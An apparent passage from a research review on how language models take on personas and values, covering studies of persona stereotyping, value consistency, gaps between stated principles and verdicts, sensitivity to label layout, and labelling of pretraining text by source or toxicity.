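The prompt stated the opinion outright, so the group label should not have mattered. Adding a label that fitted the opinion made almost no difference, but one that didn't fit lowered the political score by 16 points and cut the odds of a statement in line with the prompt by a factor of about 3.5. The models often wrote what a stereotypical member of the group would say. This looks like the caricature of conservatives in the donation experiment, except that here the prompt had ruled out the stereotype.

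Post-training helped models follow the prompt. Llama-based models with only supervised training averaged 81.1%, and those with RLHF averaged 90.3%, although the two groups also differed in their training data. The gains were larger for opinions typical of liberals and women. However, the statements that RLHF models wrote for each persona had up to 58% less variety in meaning. A model's own answer to a survey question barely predicted which side it could argue more reliably, since the two matched only 51.5% of the time.

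Like a political label, a nationality is compatible with several quite different sets of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into five types. The rarest, about 10.5% of people, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, while another, about a quarter, emphasizes no value strongly. Countries differ mainly in the proportions of each type. So when a prompt gives the speaker's nationality, a model that answers as one typical citizen adds values the prompt did not specify.

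### Consistency within a topic

Moore and colleagues also measured whether models take the same side on related questions. They collected over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability of each answer and calculated how much these probabilities varied between questions on the same topic, with a score of 0 meaning no variation.

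| | Average over topics | Euthanasia | Women's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.12 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | about 0.4 | about 0 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | not reported | not reported |

The large models were at least as consistent as people. They were more consistent on topics that few people dispute, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. The post-trained Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the undisputed topics.

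Base models were more consistent than post-trained ones, which is surprising because base models learned from many people's writing and have no trained character to keep their views consistent. This may be partly because base models have weaker preferences. A model that gave 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" on every question would get a perfect score without having any view. Post-training usually makes a model more decided, which gives it more room to contradict itself. The comparison with people has a similar problem, since each person gave a single answer rather than probabilities, and a change from "yes" to "no" counts as more variation than a change from 60% to 40%.

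These scores suggest that post-training produces firm positions that are consistent on some topics and inconsistent on others. A prompt that works well on questions about women's rights might have much less effect on questions about euthanasia. The scores don't show that base models hold coherent values.

### Principles and concrete verdicts

The easiest way to test whether a model's judgments match its stated principles is to ask for its principles and then for verdicts on particular cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They used the moral foundations questionnaire to ask the models how much considerations such as fairness matter, and had them judge 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

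The models answered each test about as consistently as people do, but their scores on the principles had almost no relationship to their verdicts. Those scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in people's verdicts, but mostly less than 8% in the models'. The moral foundations that did predict the models' verdicts were usually the wrong ones. In Claude's answers, for example, concern for purity predicted how harshly it judged unfairness.

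The evidence doesn't fully support the title's charge of hypocrisy. The human figures compare different people, whose values vary. The model figures compare repeated runs of one model with one system prompt, which may have varied mostly by chance. A model that always endorsed fairness and always condemned cheating would also show no relationship between the two, because neither would vary. The result shows that separate runs don't behave like separate people with their own principles, which agrees with what Rozen and colleagues found for prompts that don't specify a value. A good follow-up would give each run a stated value and check whether that value changes the verdicts as well as the principles.

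Newer studies compare the values a model states with the advice it gives. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) first prompts a model to state which of ten Schwartz values it would encourage in someone facing a dilemma. The model then writes advice to that person, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and another model identifies the values that the advice supports. The scores below, from 500 dilemmas, measure agreement between the stated values and those in the advice, where 1 is perfect agreement.

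| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Stated values predicted the advice better than chance but not well, and reasoning slightly reduced the agreement between the two in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of the advice. It more often kept security and concern for others' welfare. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training favours values that sound socially acceptable. Editing the finished advice brought it closer to the stated values than editing the reasoning did.

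However, the measure is strict. It counts a mismatch when a model answers that it would encourage security and then gives sensible advice that doesn't address security. Nobody's advice covers all ten values every time, so a perfect score would probably indicate bad advice.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found substantial gaps in six models, whose size varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the size also depends on the method. A model with no firm preference can look inconsistent when it is forced to choose. The paper's version of a set of moral dilemmas lets models answer that both actions are equal or that it depends, and excludes those answers when ranking the model's preferences.

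Text also differs in whether it describes ideals or facts. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and asked models whether each group has each right. On average, base models answered 12% wrong and chat models 10%. All the models showed much less bias on the statement that poor people "should have" the right to own property than on the statement that they "have" it.

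The researchers conclude that the models learned people's aspirations against bias. But a model's rejection of the version with "have" may reflect the fact that many people cannot exercise their rights. The training text contains both the ideal and the reality, and changing one word is enough to switch the model between them. An ethical instruction phrased as an ideal could likewise produce good answers about what should happen without changing what the model does in a task.

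### Verdicts that change with the labels

When sources disagree strongly, very small changes to a prompt can decide a model's moral judgement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study that gave several models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. That study had concluded that models mostly share human preferences, such as saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the models' preferences changed and often reversed. Swapping the labels between the two cases also made a notable difference.

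They also found that some attributes in the original data appeared more often under one label than under the other. If most of the options labelled "Case 1" save the young, a model that tends to pick "Case 1" whatever it says will seem to favor the young. With balanced data, some models chose at random on several of the questions.

When one option was clearly right, the models were accurate and stayed accurate under rewording. This fits the pattern that Moore and colleagues found for controversial and undisputed topics. It also fits the log-odds formula, in which a small push matters most when the model is nearly undecided. An ethical framing would also have its largest effect on questions where the model is nearly undecided, so the effect of a label is easy to mistake for the effect of the framing. Researchers can guard against this by testing every framing with several layouts.

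In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) tested more broadly whether the effect of a role carries over from one prompt or model to another. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the log-odds between two answers. They covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pairing a base model with its post-trained version.

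Post-training multiplied the average strength of these effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair, and changed some effects more than others. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The researchers fitted a multiplier for each combination to predict the effect after post-training from the effect before. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, these multipliers predicted answers to new questions significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes.

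The multipliers rarely transferred between models, however. In 40 of 42 attempts, multipliers borrowed from another pair and rescaled to fit did worse than one overall multiplier. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. When the prompt was reworded, multipliers fitted to the new wording did better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs tested, although changing only the examples or the speaker's country often did little harm. Zhou and colleagues describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable". A developer who has measured what a role prompt does in one model would therefore need to measure it again after changing the model or the wording.

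*Do LLMs Have Values?* describes models that give inconsistent answers to subjective questions but resist correction. So a verdict that changes with the layout of a question may not change when a user argues against it.

### Labelling the training text

One remedy is to label pretraining text by what kind of text it is. A prompt can then use the same label, so the model does not have to infer the source from a vague sentence like "I try to be careful".

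In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this with networks of 124 million weights, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned from both kinds of text, but the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker when they used it. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

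Removing toxic documents also worked fairly well, but made the model less capable. Labelling them made the model less likely to produce bad text while keeping its ability to recognise and understand it. Labelling also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by training with labels, even when the labels covered the last half of the data. According to Korbak and colleagues, later work got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text.

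The result has two limitations. The same classifier wrote the labels and measured the improvement, so the model may partly have learned to match the classifier's tendencies. And when another model searched for prompts that would cause offensive replies, it kept finding prompts that drew more offensive ones through all ten rounds, although the model trained with labels stayed far safer than the ordinary one.

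In the Bayesian account, a good label is strong evidence about the source of a text. In the earlier example of careful and careless sources, a framing lowered the chance of harm from 0.49 to 0.19. A label that appears on 99% of careful text and 1% of careless text would multiply the odds of a careful source by 99 and lower the chance of harm to about 0.07.

A label can also name only a document's source, leaving the model to learn how good that source is. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average test results of an ordinary one while using 33% less data.

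Users could then steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited the task, such as factquizmaster.com, raised its average score over ten tests by 0.5 points, and the ordinary model's by 0.1. Wikipedia's address made the output of both models less toxic, but had more effect on the model trained with addresses. The ordinary model had presumably learned some of the association between addresses and kinds of writing from addresses that appear within web text.

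The addresses still helped training when they were scrambled into meaningless codes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Something similar made the difference in the arithmetic worlds, where the model needed some way to tell which agents belonged together.

However, training with labels can make a model worse at continuing unlabelled prompts, which are the kind people usually write. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 artificial grammars, which differ in five two-way choices. For some models, half the training texts began with labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled text and checked whether they could finish it grammatically.

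| Choices labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a prompt of five tokens, the models trained with labels almost always failed. Probes showed that these models failed because they had not identified which grammar the text came from. A network that can often read the source from a label has less need to infer it from a few words. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels matched the one trained without them, and some did slightly better.

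"You are a careful doctor" is a short prompt without a label. If this result applies to ordinary language, labelling could weaken such prompts unless the developer also puts a label in the system prompt. The order of training might reduce the problem, since Gao and colleagues ended training with unlabelled text, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout. The artificial grammars also give far fewer clues per token than an English sentence does.

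Labels work best when sources disagree with each other, because they can indicate which source the model should follow. They help less when text that reflects one value doesn't reliably reflect another. A toxicity label doesn't measure honesty, for example, so each additional value needs its own classifier. Labeling is hardest when sources don't practice the values they state. A classifier will probably mark a company's code of conduct as good, and nothing in the text reveals whether the company follows it. Developers may have to write text that connects stated values to behavior themselves, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with documents in which AI systems behave well.
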